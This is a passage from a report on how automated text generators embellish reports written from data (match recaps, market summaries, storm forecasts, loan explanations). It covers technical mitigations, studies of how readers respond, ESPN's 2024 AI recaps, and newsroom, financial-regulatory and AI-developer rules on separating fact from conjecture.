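The average report shrank from about 334 words to 206. The rule removes many statements about the next opponent, but it can leave an embellishment that shares a sentence with a correct number. The sentence in which Dwight Howard "persevered" also includes his "monstrous double-double" of 26 points and 13 rebounds. Those totals are in the table, so the rule would keep "persevered" and "monstrous".

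Trimming also made one system more repetitive. By Wang's count, 97.8% of its sentences began with the score and a claim that one team "were the superior shooters". In one generated example, the Lakers made 48% of their shots and the Jazz 47%, but the Jazz made a higher share of their three-point shots, 30% against 24%. Cleaning can therefore leave an evaluative stock phrase in place and even make it more common.

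Wang then added a second training task, in which a system had to match each number it wrote to the correct cell of an empty table. In a manual check of reports on 30 games, the share of sentences with wrong claims fell from 11.8% to 8.9%, but the share of ungrounded sentences stayed at about 3%.

Stricter cleaning of training data can make a model omit a lot of content. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, trained a network on only the cleanest 20% of WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies paired with tables. PARENT precision was barely higher than with the full dataset (76.3 versus 75.9), while recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7.

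### Computing the content first

If a program does the arithmetic, a language model has fewer chances to get a figure wrong. Yang, Deng and Kan (2025), in *KAHAN*, built a system of this kind for market reports. It receives a table of daily prices for assets such as share indices, bonds and oil, and produces a report in four stages:

1. A language model writes questions that an analyst might ask about each asset, then writes code to answer them.
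2. A computer runs the code and returns figures such as moving averages.
3. The model turns the figures into short insights about single assets, then about pairs, groups and the whole market.
4. The model combines the insights into a report.

With GPT-4o, an automatic judge gave these reports 8.26 out of 10 for quality, compared with 6.89 for reports from a direct prompt. Accuracy did not improve, as an automatic check found 98.2% of statements correct, compared with 99.7% for the direct prompt.

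In a sample of 30 reports, the average number of causal statements rose from 1.53 to 4.87. One report stated that changes in the ten-year US bond yield influenced a sector's performance. Yang and colleagues treat such statements as a sign of better insight, but prices can show only that yields and the sector moved together. Their accuracy check used calculated figures and finance articles from Wikipedia. Those articles may confirm that bond yields affect bank shares in general, but not that they did so on a particular day.

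GPT-4o made 63% of its errors in interpreting market mood, 28% in calculations and 9% in copying figures. This is because the model interprets the figures in the third stage instead of just putting them into words. Limiting embellishment would therefore require restricting that stage too.

Readers disagreed about the value of the extra analysis. A trader ranked the KAHAN report most useful in 80% of 30 cases, while an analyst did so in only 20% and preferred a more concise alternative in 56.7%.

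Symbolic retrieval gives the model worked examples instead of computed insights. Jobanputra and Demberg (2024), in *TeamSaarLST at the GEM'24 Data-to-text Task*, used it in a competition on turning small sets of facts, such as a dish's country, region and ingredient, into text. A program searches the training data for examples with the same properties and a similar number of facts, then adds them to the prompt. Mixtral 8x7B writes the text, and a second model takes over if the program cannot read Mixtral's answer.

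Jobanputra and Demberg (2025) report in *Team SaarLST at the GEM’24 D2T Task* that their system ranked first for avoiding additions in the official human ratings, scoring 5.66 out of 7 to the runner-up's 5.60. The runner-up did better on facts altered to conflict with what models learn in training.

The ratings do not show how much the retrieval helped, because the competition did not include the same system without it. The examples were also plain statements of fact. A program that retrieved dramatic match reports would probably pass their style on to the model.

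### Controlling words during generation

Fillippova's main method keeps all the training texts but tells the network how well the table supports each one. The simpler of two scores is the share of the text's distinct words that are missing from the table:

h = 1 − |W_text ∩ W_table| ÷ |W_text|

"Harbor beat Valley 102-99" has four words if the score counts as one. Only "beat" is missing from the table, so *h* is 0.25. In "Harbor stunned heartbroken Valley 102-99", two of the five words are missing, so *h* is 0.4. Like PARENT-T, the measure penalises "beat" as much as "stunned".

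The second score uses two networks, only one of which receives the table as input. A word counts as unsupported if the network with the table fails to predict it and the network without the table gives it a higher probability. This method can count simple inferences as supported, such as calling a man a footballer when his table lists football clubs.

Fillippova sorted the texts into five equal groups by score and added a tag for the group to each input. During training, the network learned what kind of text went with each tag. To generate a new biography, it received the tag for the best-supported group. People then rated 200 outputs:

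| Training | Faithful | Table cells covered | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 51% | 4.5 | 90% |
| Tags from word overlap | 76% | 4.3 | 93% |
| Tags from two networks | 66% | 4.5 | 96% |

The second set of tags improved faithfulness without reducing coverage. But each tag describes a whole text, and *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) argues that hallucinations arise from individual words. For example, a 300-word match report that used the word "heartbroken" once would probably get the same tag as one that didn't use it.

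Confident decoding does work word by word. Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Facts*, gave each word a confidence score:

C = A + (1 − A) × P

*A* measures, from 0 to 1, how much the network draws on the table when it generates the word. *P* is the probability that a separate language model, which learns common sentence patterns, assigns to the word. A word scores high if it comes from the table or is a routine part of the sentence. The values below are invented to show how the formula would score words in a match report.

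| Word | A | P | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "102" | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| "beat" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| "heartbroken" | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| "nerve", after "held their" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.93 |

The formula catches "heartbroken" because the word is both unsupported and unexpected, but it misses the end of "held their nerve" because the phrase is so common that the pattern model predicts it. Sports reports contain many such clichés, so the method might remove original embellishments and leave familiar ones.

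In training, confident decoding mostly skips reference words with low confidence scores. During generation, it favours words with high scores, and some versions delete any word that scores below a threshold. One table contained a man's birth details and the caption "FBI surveillance photo". An ordinary network generated a sentence describing him as a criminal defence attorney. With confident decoding, the sentence ended after "is an American", which is safer but tells the reader very little.

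People rated 500 biographies from each system:

| System | Faithful | Coverage | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 79.6% | 39.4% | 93.6% |
| With confident decoding | 86.8% | 37.8% | 94.6% |
| Second network | 75.6% | 38.4% | 95.2% |
| With confident decoding, moderate threshold | 79.4% | 38.7% | 97.0% |
| With confident decoding, strict threshold | 84.8% | 38.7% | 89.6% |

The strict threshold made texts more faithful but less fluent. The raters also accepted information from the reference text, so an unsupported word could pass if the Wikipedia author had used it.

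Both sets of results are dated. They come from small networks that wrote single-sentence biographies, and *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation with Question-Answer Blueprints* (2025) notes that fine-tuned pretrained models have outperformed a similar network from 2019. Tian and colleagues' formula depends on the design of those networks, so developers cannot apply it directly to a current language model. Filippova's tags would work with any design, but a developer would need to retrain the model on tagged texts, which someone who only writes prompts cannot do.

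The general idea of controlling words during generation survives. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey, covers several such methods for reducing hallucinations in models that describe images. For legal texts, *CoCoLex* (2025) mixes a model's own predictions with words copied from the source and copies more when the model is uncertain. The weight on the model's predictions is

λ = exp(−H)

Here *H* is the model's uncertainty about the next word, from 0 to 1, so the weight never falls below about 0.37. Like confident decoding, this approach could allow clichés that the source does not support, because a model can assign a very high probability to the next word in a cliché.

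### Telling the model not to explain

Instructions are the easiest control to apply because they require no training. *Stock Pattern Assistant (SPA)* (Neela, 2025) combines them with restricted input. The program divides a share's daily closing prices into runs of consecutive rises or consecutive falls, and attaches to each run any listed event from within two trading days of it. A language model receives only this summary, with instructions to use nothing else and "not infer causality".

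The published examples do not fully follow these instructions. In one, Apple shares rose 5.41% over seven trading days with no listed events nearby, and the generated text attributes the rise to "persistent market momentum rather than a reaction to discrete announcements". This wording asserts one cause and rules out another. Neela describes this as the intended behaviour for runs without events, so the design conflicts with its own prompt.

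An empty event list is also poor evidence that there was no news, because Neela used curated sample events instead of a live news feed and a real announcement could be missing. In discussing a fall in Charles Schwab's shares, the paper also calls the same event partnership-related in one place and policy-related in another.

Apple's long run does not need a special explanation either. If prices were equally likely to rise or fall each day, a run would last at least seven days with probability (½)⁶, or 1 in 64. Apple had 57 runs in the sample, so the chance of at least one that long would be

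1 − (63/64)⁵⁷ ≈ 59%

A faithful version would report the rise and how long it lasted, then state that the event list had no entries for those dates. A developer could enforce this by rejecting phrases such as "reflecting momentum" after generation. Neela scored the explanations with an internal rubric and did not test them on readers, so it is unknown whether the plainer version would be less useful.

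### Explaining a prediction

Some financial reports explain why a statistical model made a prediction. A method called SHAP can provide part of that explanation as data by estimating how much each input contributed to the prediction, but a language model can still misreport those contributions.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) examines an explanation written for a loan applicant seeking $92,000, a full year's income. The credit model estimated a 94% risk of default. Phi-2, a small language model, received the four most important factors and wrote the explanation. Phi-2 wrongly described the applicant's age, income and plan to start a venture as raising the risk, when the calculations showed that all three lowered it. It also omitted the size of the loan, by far the largest factor.

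This is one case from a small, old model and gives no failure rate. Pratama and Tseng suggest that the model relied on general beliefs about lending, such as that new ventures are risky, instead of the figures. They propose three automatic checks:

- Membership: every factor in the text was among those supplied.
- Direction: the text correctly states whether each factor raised or lowered the risk.
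- Coverage: the text mentions the most important factor.

If the text fails, the system should publish a fixed template instead.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, cite these failures and test a way to prevent similar ones. Their reports describe how the importance of different inputs to a stock prediction model changed over six months. The language model, Qwen3-32B, had to cite a numbered piece of evidence for each factual claim. The researchers gradually did more of its reasoning for it:

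| Evidence supplied | Claims that matched the evidence | Correct trends | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly figures | 69.6% | 34.0% | 52.5% |
| Monthly figures and calculated trends | 90.3% | 99.0% | 57.3% |
| Figures, trends and comparisons between inputs | 99.6% | 93.1% | 100% |

These scores apply to a structured list of claims that the model wrote alongside each report. To check the prose, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read 400 of the reports written with the most evidence. It gave them 4.93 out of 5 for staying within the evidence, but 2.03 for combining it into a coherent interpretation. The researchers suggest that the constraints limited the writing, but they did not have Claude score any unconstrained reports, so the size of this effect is unknown.

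Ten non-expert readers found the reports more appealing when they included comparisons with similar past periods, rating them 3.62 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.16 without the comparisons. But the past periods were weak predictors of the market, and a simpler method based on recent returns was more accurate in six of nine tests. Readers may therefore value context that has little predictive use.

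### Checking and rewriting each claim

The same approach could work for a match report. The check below is an illustration, not a tested system. It uses the five grades from the Harbor and Valley example:

1. Split the report into claims, treating each evaluative or emotional word as a separate claim.
2. Grade each claim as stated, calculated, norm-dependent, absent cause or absent emotion.
3. Look up stated claims, recalculate calculated ones and apply a licensing threshold to norm-dependent ones. Search the source data for any evidence of a cause or emotion.
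4. Keep, qualify or delete each claim.
5. Check the rewritten report again, because the rewriting may have added something.

For the dramatised report of Harbor's win, with "a narrow win" added, the check would produce these results:

| Claim | Grade | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Harbor won 102-99 | Stated | Keep |
| Harbor scored 30 in the third quarter | Stated | Keep |
| Harbor trailed at half-time | Calculated | Keep |
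| "A narrow win" | Norm-dependent | Keep if the newsroom has a suitable threshold; otherwise write "a three-point win" |
| "Stunned" | Norm-dependent | Replace with "beat", because the data contain no pre-match odds |
| A half-time talk inspired Harbor | Absent cause | Delete |
| "Heartbroken" | Absent emotion | Delete |

To qualify a claim, the program has to weaken it to something the data support. Changing the sentence to "a half-time talk may have inspired Harbor" would not be enough, because readers would still believe there was a talk. If the data included an interview in which the coach gave this explanation, the report could attribute it to the coach.

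The program would miss some unsupported claims and remove some supported ones. Suppose a report contains 20 claims, five of them unsupported, and the program removes 80% of the unsupported claims and 10% of the supported ones. On average, one unsupported claim and 13.5 supported ones would remain, so the unsupported share would fall from 25% to about 7%.

The first two steps are the hardest to automate, since even human annotators disagree about which opinions to mark. Checking claims one at a time would also miss important omissions and claims arranged in a misleading order.

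## How far a report may embellish

People disagree about which unsupported claims a program should remove from a report. Some would remove them all. Others would keep colourful language that no reader takes literally, or embellishment that readers have asked for or know about. Three invented cases show where these positions differ.

| Report | Source data | Dramatised sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Match report | Harbor's 102-99 win over Valley, with the quarter scores | "Harbor broke Valley hearts." |
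| Earnings report | Northgate, a retailer: revenue $210 million, up from $200 million; profit $18 million, down from $20 million; analysts expected a profit of $17 million | "Northgate defied nervous shoppers to post a stellar profit." |
| Storm forecast | Gusts of 50 mph and 30 mm of rain between 18:00 and midnight; a 20% chance of gusts above 60 mph | "A monster storm will bring a night of terror to the coast." |

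### Only supported statements

The main argument for the strict position is that readers treat a report as testimony. When a journalist writes that Valley's fans were heartbroken, readers can assume that the journalist saw them or spoke to them. A program that received only the scores for each quarter did neither, but its sentence looks the same. Readers have no good reason to believe the program's sentence, even if it is true.

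Scale makes the problem worse. A journalist who overuses a phrase affects only their own articles, but one line in Lede AI's templates appeared in more than 140 articles. The strict position is also the easiest to enforce, because an editor can check each sentence against the data without guessing how readers will take it.

Under the strict position, a report may still include evaluation if a norm supports it, and Harbor's comeback from ten points down is a good story without claims about heartbreak. This is the response to critics who say strict reports are dull.

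Norms are a weaker point because someone has to choose them. Northgate's profit was about 6% above the analysts' forecast (18 ÷ 17 ≈ 1.06) but 10% below the previous year's. A newsroom that compares profits only with forecasts might set a threshold that allows "stellar", while one that compares them with the previous year's might require "poor". A strict report should therefore give both comparisons and leave out the adjective, or at least state which comparison the adjective is based on.

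Strong language about the storm might persuade residents to take shelter, but repeated exaggeration could make later warnings less effective. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants used forecasts and advice to decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice. They followed the advice less when it had produced more false alarms, although small differences in the false alarm rate had little effect. Adding the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions. The experiment did not test word choice, but it suggests that "a 20% chance of gusts above 60 mph" may be more useful than "monster".

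### Colour that no reader takes literally

The second position judges a report by what readers take it to mean. Readers of "Thoone slays Dordrecht", a headline from the soccer-reporting program PASS, take "slays" figuratively and learn that Thoone's goal decided the match, which the data support. On this view, a checker who marks "slays" as unsupported has misread the headline.

A checker can apply this idea by asking what a typical reader would still believe after discounting the exaggeration, and then testing that belief against the data:

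| Phrase | What readers probably still believe | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "Thoone slays Dordrecht" | Thoone scored the winning goal | Yes |
| "Harbor broke Valley hearts" | Valley lost a close match, and their supporters were disappointed | The first part |
| "Harbor held their nerve" | Harbor's players stayed calm under pressure | No |
| "A half-time talk turned the game" | There was a talk, and it changed the result | No |

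Some figures of speech are therefore acceptable by convention, but invented events and causes are not, because readers take those literally. "Broke Valley hearts" is borderline. A reader can reasonably infer that Valley's supporters were disappointed, as supporters usually are after a narrow defeat, but the phrase adds nothing that the score did not already suggest.

Similarly, US courts often dismiss securities fraud claims about vague corporate optimism, which lawyers call puffery, on the grounds that reasonable investors do not rely on it. "Stellar" might count as puffery, but "defied nervous shoppers" would be harder to excuse because it implies that consumers had become reluctant to spend, and Northgate's accounts contain no evidence of that.

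The case for allowing embellishment is weakest for storms. Words that are figures of speech in a match report can have official meanings in a weather warning. For example, the US National Weather Service uses "considerable" and "catastrophic" as categories of expected damage in flash flood warnings. "Monster" has no official meaning, so a resident deciding whether to drive home cannot tell how much of it is exaggeration.

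There is also little evidence about which phrases readers discount. A lifelong basketball fan may ignore "held their nerve" as a cliché, while someone new to the sport may believe it.

### Embellishment by request or with a label

One argument for allowing embellishment is that, if the reader consents, a rule against it protects nobody and stops people from getting a text they want. A supporter who asks for a dramatic, one-sided account of Harbor's win knows what they are getting. Novelists are not liars for the same reason.

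It can be hard to tell whether a user has agreed to let a program invent details. "Make it exciting" is a request about style, and a program can meet it by starting with Harbor's ten-point deficit and building up to the fourth quarter. The request doesn't clearly allow the program to invent anything. "Imagine the scene in the dressing room at half-time" does ask for invention, so a program that responds with a rousing speech has done what the user wanted.

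The reader may also be someone other than the person who requested the report. Investors who never asked for an upbeat tone might read the upbeat summary that Northgate's publicity department requested. A supporter might post the dramatic match report online without the prompt that produced it, and readers would have no reason to think the dressing-room scene was fictional.

A label could solve that problem, but only if it tells readers which sentences lack support. "Written with AI" tells them only how the text was produced. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, tested such labels in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling headlines as AI-generated made people think them less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a program had written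 them. A general label can therefore reduce trust in correct scores as well as in invented feelings, so a specific one, such as "The scores are real, but the crowd scenes are imagined", would be more useful.

A parent might reasonably ask for a bedtime story about the storm outside. A public forecast is different because many people see only a headline or phone alert and never see the label.

Applied to the three sentences, the positions disagree less than their general statements suggest:

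| Sentence | Only supported statements | Conventional colour | Request or label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harbor broke Valley hearts." | Replace with "Harbor beat Valley by three" | Probably keep | Keep if the reader asked for drama |
| "Northgate defied nervous shoppers to post a stellar profit." | Replace with the figures | Delete the shoppers; "stellar" is debatable | Delete, because the investors did not ask for it |
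| "A monster storm will bring a night of terror to the coast." | Replace with the gusts, rain and probability | Delete, because readers may act on it | Keep only in a story that the reader requested |

The positions differ mainly on match reports and similar entertainment. For reports on earnings and storms, where readers may lose money or get hurt, those who hold the second or third position have good reasons to reach nearly the same conclusion as those who hold the first.

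### How readers rate automated news

The case for allowing embellishment would be stronger if it made reports much better to read. Researchers have compared automated and human-written news since the early 2010s, but mostly to find out whether readers accept automated news.

In an early experiment, *Enter the Robot Journalist* (Clerwall, 2014), students read a report on an American football game written by either a journalist or a program. They tended to call the program's text descriptive, boring and objective, but could not reliably tell whether a journalist or a program had written the report they read.

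In *Readers' Perception of Computer-Generated News*, Graefe, Haim and colleagues (2018) separated the effect of the text from the effect of the byline. Each of 986 people rated one sports article and one finance article. Some articles were written by journalists and others by programs, and the researchers varied whether the byline named a journalist or a program. Readers rated the computer-written articles as more credible but less readable. They also rated articles with a human byline slightly higher, whoever had written them. The pattern was similar for sport and finance.

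*Automated Journalism* (Graefe and Bohlken, 2020), a meta-analysis of 12 studies with 4,473 participants, found no overall difference in credibility between automated and human-written news. Human-written news had a small advantage in quality and a very large one in readability.

These results do not show that readers want embellishment. Human writers may have scored better on readability because they varied their sentences, chose better details or explained the background, none of which requires unsupported statements. None of the three studies compared two versions of the same report that differed only in unsupported language. The programs also predate current language models, which write much more fluently, so the readability gap may have shrunk or disappeared. The credibility results are more relevant, because they suggest that plain writing does not make readers distrust a report.

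*Generative AI-Based Virtual Sportscaster for Baseball* (2025) compared three versions of spoken AI commentary: one neutral, one supportive, and one supportive with game data. Parents from a youth baseball team in Hsinchu, Taiwan, watched all three and rated how exciting each was and how they felt about its style. The researchers also analysed the parents' comments.

The parents liked the AI commentary overall, especially the version with advanced statistics, which they found clearer and more credible. Some noticed that the emotional tone did not match what was happening in the game. The researchers concluded that neither emotion nor raw data is enough on its own, and proposed adjusting the tone to the audience and selecting data from the key moments.

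The study cannot fully separate the effects of data and supportive tone, because it had no neutral version with data, which might have been just as credible as the supportive one. The audience was also unusual, since parents watching youth baseball may welcome encouragement that would irritate neutral fans. Supportive commentary can also be accurate, as when it praises a good hit. Still, the complaints about mismatched tone suggest that some listeners notice when the emotion does not fit the game.

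### ESPN's recaps of 2024

ESPN's automated recaps show that a report can disappoint readers without inventing drama. In September 2024, ESPN announced that it would use generative AI to write recaps for the National Women's Soccer League and the Premier Lacrosse League. According to Front Office Sports' *ESPN Defends AI Game Coverage Amid Backlash*, a spokesperson said this would let ESPN cover every match in both leagues for the first time and free its staff for features, analysis and breaking news. A human editor would review each recap.

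Fans and journalists objected before the first recap appeared, and many doubted that such coverage would help the two sports. ESPN's promotional graphic also had the wrong date for one match and the wrong record for one team. The lacrosse league's president, Paul Rabil, defended the plan as an addition to existing coverage.

ESPN's recap of Alex Morgan's farewell match, a 4-1 defeat for the San Diego Wave, appeared that weekend and left out the farewell. Awful Announcing accepted that everything in the recap might be accurate but called ESPN's recaps "poorly written". ESPN added Morgan to the recap the next morning, about 12 hours after publication. One of its writers had covered the farewell in a separate article, but the link was easy to miss. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and failures involving AI, lists the case as one in which the recap "missed the emotional context".

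Restraint was only part of the problem. The recap left out the most important fact, yet it called Morgan's teammate Kennedy Wesley "the standout player, contributing defensively as well as on offense", in a match where the team conceded four goals. That may have been fair, but it is an evaluative expression, and readers could not tell what it was based on.

Missing data may not fully explain the omission either. Morgan took a penalty, which the goalkeeper saved, and left the field early in the first half. A match feed would normally include both events, so the program may have had Morgan's name and left it out. The program probably had no record of the retirement, which Morgan had announced three days earlier.

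Field Level Media's *Wave fall to Courage in Alex Morgan's farewell match* (2024), a sports agency's report published the same evening, included the announcement, the saved penalty and the crowd of 26,516. It opened with the farewell and described the visitors as having "spoiled" it. Most readers would accept that word, given a record of the retirement and the result.

An instruction to add emotion would not have fixed ESPN's recap. A program might have described the crowd as miserable because of the 4-1 home defeat, but the crowd chanted Morgan's name while players from the match surrounded and applauded her. The program needed a list of retirements, milestones and returns from injury, and a rule for when to mention them. The editor who reviewed the recap could have added the missing information, but either did not notice the omission or did not think it worth correcting.

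### Newsroom rules

The closest UK rule is clause 1 of the Editors' Code of Practice, which came into force in its current form in January 2025. Under *The Code in full* (Editors' Code of Practice Committee, 2025), the press may editorialise and campaign but "must distinguish clearly between comment, conjecture and fact". The press must also take care not to publish inaccurate, misleading or distorted information, including headlines that the text does not support.

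The Code binds newspapers, magazines and online news publishers that have signed a contract with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), the regulator that enforces it. Other publishers can adopt the same standard. The Guardian's *Editorial code of practice* (2026), for example, contains an almost identical clause.

Using AI does not change these duties. Steigenberger writes for IPSO in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* that the Code covers all published content, whatever tools produced it, and that the publisher is always responsible for it.

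Neither the Code nor Steigenberger's article discusses reports written from data, so what follows is inference. If the program had only scores, "A half-time talk turned the game" would be conjecture at best, and a publisher who printed it as fact would seem to breach the clause. Most readers would recognise "thriller" as comment. "Heartbroken Valley fans" is harder to classify, because it is a factual claim about people but reads like descriptive colour.

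Two other provisions limit what a complaint could achieve. The preamble protects the freedom to be partisan and to entertain, which would probably cover a match report for one club's supporters. A publisher also has to correct an inaccuracy only if it is significant. IPSO judges each case on its merits, and could well consider invented terror in a storm report significant, but might not consider an invented mood at a basketball match significant.

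In 2023, the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, required staff to treat any generative AI output as "unvetted source material" and not to use ChatGPT to create publishable content (Barrett, *Standards around generative AI*). A later update allowed experiments such as translating stories into Spanish, provided that the content began with an AP journalist's work and a journalist edited the result (America's Newspapers, *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*).

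AP revised its guidelines again in July 2026. Journalists may now use AI for early research, document summaries, headlines and similar tasks, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), which summarises another site's report. AI may not replace original reporting, fact-checking or editorial judgement, and a journalist must review everything it produces.

AP has also published automated earnings reports for about a decade, along with some sports previews and recaps. Front Office Sports describes the recaps as the work of generative AI, but the AP statement it quotes refers only to "artificial intelligence and automation". The earnings reports long predate current language models. AP adds a disclaimer to automated stories, from which readers can learn how a story was produced but not what supports any particular phrase.

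AP's 2023 guidance doesn't mention tone, drama or causes. Under AP's general sourcing standards, a journalist who treats a generated match report as unvetted material should look for a source for "a half-time talk turned the game" and delete the sentence if there is none. Journalists have to decide for themselves whether "impressive" also needs a source.

The BBC's approach is more restrictive, according to the trade magazine Broadcast. *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance* describes an instruction telling staff not to use generative AI for factual research or news stories. This would seem to rule out a language model that writes match reports directly from scores, whether or not it embellishes them, though it might not cover an older system of rules and templates. Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*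 reports that the BBC's wider Editorial Guidelines, in effect since September 2025, also contain more about AI than the 2019 version.

Newsroom policies on AI are often vague. CNTI (2026), the report of a working group on AI and journalism, cites three academic studies that together covered 97 newsroom policies. It found that few guidelines state their priorities in concrete terms, and that some permit "proper" or "appropriate" uses without defining either word. The guidelines also rarely give practical advice on tools from outside suppliers, such as those that provided many local papers with automated match reports.

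More specific rules may come. The Society of Professional Journalists, a US organisation, is revising its voluntary code of ethics for the first time since 2014 (ABC News, *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*, 2026).

### Rules for financial communications

Financial regulators separate fact from interpretation more strictly than newsrooms do, but their rules apply to fewer writers. In the United States, Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) applies to its member brokerage firms, but not to a newspaper that publishes an automated market summary.

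Under the FINRA rule summarised in *Communications with the Public*, communications must be fair and balanced, provide a sound basis for evaluating the facts, and include any material fact whose absence would make them misleading. The rule prohibits false, misleading, promissory or exaggerated claims. The definitions in *2210. Communications with the Public* include messages to 25 or fewer retail investors, so the rule also covers a letter that a program writes for a single client.

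In June 2024, FINRA's Regulatory Notice 24-09 reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A broker who sends clients the Northgate sentence about a "stellar profit" and leaves out the 10% fall has probably omitted a material fact. FINRA has no list of forbidden adjectives, but "stellar" may also count as exaggerated. Unlike the puffery defence in court, the ban on exaggeration does not obviously depend on whether an investor believed the claim.

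Rule 2210 has generally barred firms from projecting how an investment will perform, but it is also changing. FINRA (2026) proposed to allow projections and targeted returns, under conditions meant to ensure that firms derive them from "a sound basis". In June 2026, it removed an explicit requirement for a reasonable basis from the proposal. FINRA argues in its *Response to Comments* (2026) that the general content standards provide equivalent protection.

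According to *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission had approved the change by late October. A generated report for a broker's clients will therefore be able to include a projected return, but the firm would still lack a sound basis for the figure if a language model made it up.

The European Union has the most direct rule. Article 3 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/958* (2016) requires anyone who produces an investment recommendation to clearly distinguish facts from "interpretations, estimates, opinions and other types of non-factual information". They must also name their important sources, label forecasts and price targets, and state the main assumptions behind them. They must be able to substantiate the recommendation if the regulator asks.

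The rule covers people who produce or pass on recommendations, including banks, investment firms and independent analysts. An ordinary daily summary that says "Shares fell on rate fears" would probably fall outside it, because that sentence is not a recommendation by itself. If a bank's program used the same sentence to justify selling retail shares, the rule would apply, and the program would have to present the fall as a fact and the fears as an interpretation, for example, "The index fell 0.4%. In our view, concern about interest rates contributed."

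Articles 9 and 10 also matter for systems that rewrite analysts' work. Article 9 requires a summary of someone else's recommendation to be clear, not misleading and identified as a summary. Article 10 requires anyone who substantially alters a recommendation to describe the alteration in detail. A summariser that added a cause the analyst never gave could breach Article 9, and also Article 10 if the addition was substantial.

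The regulation dates from 2016 and does not mention generated text. Article 2 requires the name and job title of every person involved in producing a recommendation. It does not specify whom to name if a program wrote the whole recommendation, although the firm that publishes it would still have to identify itself.

### AI developers' rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave. These documents guide the companies' training and do not bind the newsrooms or brokers that use the models. Both companies revise them, so the provisions below come from particular versions.

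OpenAI's Model Spec (February 2025 version) sets a default that a model should not mislead the user, either by intentionally stating something untrue or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Users can override this default with an explicit instruction, for instance to play a role. A separate provision forbids a model from steering users towards an agenda of its own, and lists selective emphasis as one way it might do so.

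The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models rules out white lies as well as serious ones, along with false impressions that a model creates intentionally through technically true statements or selective framing. These standards apply to sincere assertions, so persuasive writing, brainstorming and role-play that the user has set up do not count as lying.

None of these provisions deals specifically with reports written from data, but they fit the third position fairly well. A user who asks for an imagined dressing-room scene has asked for fiction, so the model may write it. A user who supplies four quarter scores and asks for a match report would reasonably expect the model to treat its statements as sincere. "Make it exciting" falls between these two requests. It is more safely read as permitting lively wording but not invented events, because a user who wants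 fiction can easily ask for it.

The provisions on lying also depend on intention, and a model that writes "heartbroken Valley fans" because journalists often write such things may not be trying to deceive anyone. Both documents also call for accurate expressions of confidence. That is probably the better basis for an objection, since the model states something as fact without evidence.

The case is harder when third parties read the report. If a club's press officer asks Claude or ChatGPT for a rousing report and publishes it without a label, supporters do not know what the press officer requested. The exceptions for role-play and persuasive writing do not settle what the model should do when it can foresee this. It could write the report and point out which statements the scores do not support, so that the press officer can check, remove or label them before publication.
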